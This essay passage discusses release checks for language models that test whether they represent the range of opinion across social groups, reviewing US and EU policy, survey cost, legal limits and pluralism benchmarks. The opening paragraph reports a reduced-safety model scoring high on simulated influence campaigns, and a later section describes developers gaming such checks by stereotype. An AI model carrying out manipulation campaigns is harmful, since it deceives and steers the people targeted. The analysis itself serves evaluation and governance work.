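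The system card applies thresholds to other risks, and one case shows why a release check needs a rule for unclear results. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on two simulated influence campaigns, within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaigns had targeted simulated users, and released the model. The ordinary version refused these tasks, so the decision may well have been sound. But a threshold is less binding if the developer can call a result inconclusive and release the model anyway, whereas equivalence testing counts an inconclusive result as a failure.

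### What governments ask for

The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists harmful bias and homogenisation as one of 12 risks. This category includes unequal performance between groups and output that is too uniform. The profile's suggested measures include checking that training data isn't too uniform or too heavily AI-generated. But the profile is voluntary guidance and sets no limit on how much variety a model may lose.

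US federal procurement rules have more force. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to add new terms to their contracts for language models. Agencies must enforce two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to a Department of Energy letter about the policy (2026). Neither principle requires a model to represent the disagreement between groups. A chatbot that declined to take sides could be ideologically neutral and still be unable to describe what either side thinks.

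The memo also relies mainly on disclosure. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* reports that it doesn't prohibit any particular model and only requires vendors to supply information. According to ExecutiveGov, agencies must request items including an acceptable use policy and documentation of the model, and may also ask for evaluation results. An agency could presumably ask for a test of group disagreement this way. Lawfare criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for exempting existing contracts.

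The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is closer in form to a release gate. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept from their most capable models, and to hold back any model that exceeds it. They must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A company could in principle include the loss of minority views, but the code doesn't require it to measure that loss.

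### Passing by stereotype

A release check that rewards differences between groups gives developers a reason to produce them. They could train a model on published survey results until it matched the groups on familiar topics, but it might still caricature them on other topics. Using new questions for each test makes this harder, as does including questions on which the groups agree.

Wu and Bodhwani suggest another safeguard, which is to check whether naming a group moves the model's answers closer to that group's real ones:

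improvement = distance from the group's answers without the label − distance with the label

Suppose 60% of a district supports a proposal. The model answers yes 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when the prompt names the district. Naming the district moves the answers in the right direction but overshoots, so the error grows from 10 points to 35, an improvement of −25 points. Wu and Bodhwani add that any improvement should hold when the prompt is reworded and shouldn't change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

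The choice of groups can determine the result as much as the model does. A developer could test by age and gender because its model passes those tests, and leave out the division between the centre and the suburbs. Merging two opposed groups would hide the difference between them, while splitting one group in two would double its weight in a test that counts every group equally. The developer should publish the groups and their weights before testing, and people outside the company should be able to propose others.

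### Cost and the law

The survey itself needn't be expensive. Asking 500 people in each of four districts 20 questions each would provide 40,000 answers and cost $10,000 at $5 per person. It would cost more if people had to read and rate long responses, and much more if it had to cover small groups. Finding 500 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population means contacting about 50,000 people at random.

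Using simulated respondents to save money would defeat the purpose of the gate. Huang and colleagues' method for deciding how many simulated answers to trust needs real people's answers to similar questions, and it measures a model's mismatch with people but can't correct it. Naseem and colleagues' fully automated benchmark would be even worse as a gate meant to catch lost disagreement, because it gives higher scores for low sensitivity to demographics.

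The law limits what a developer may do with demographic information. EU data protection law lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion and political opinions only under specific conditions, such as explicit consent. That complicates the survey but doesn't rule it out. Acting on the results can be harder. In the United States, for example, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust hiring test scores by race, sex or religion, so a developer couldn't safely repair a hiring tool by adjusting applicants' scores according to their group.

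But a developer can measure whether a model represents groups accurately without making it treat individual users differently. The diversity check in the example compares the model's answers with survey results, which doesn't require knowing any chatbot user's ethnicity or religion.

### When public opinion is the wrong target

A gate should apply only to the use it was designed for. The city's test would be harmful for a medical chatbot, which shouldn't repeat a myth as often as the public believes it. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish describing what people think from deciding how a system should act on it. A tool for public debate might deliberately give neglected arguments more space than their support would justify, and a proportional gate would reject it even though it works as intended.

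For a general-purpose chatbot, a test of Overton pluralism would usually be more suitable. It measures whether people in each group find their views fairly represented in the answer. The developer could set a minimum share of each group's opinions that an answer must cover, and a limit on claims that hardly anyone supports. The minimum would be difficult to set. None of the eight models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested covered more than 41% of opinions on average, so a requirement to cover half would have blocked them all.

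A diversity check for release would also need a benchmark that doesn't seem to exist yet. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 studies available by October 2026, and only four met their criteria for testing Overton pluralism against real people's views. All four used a population as a whole, without testing whether the answers covered the views of particular countries or demographic groups.
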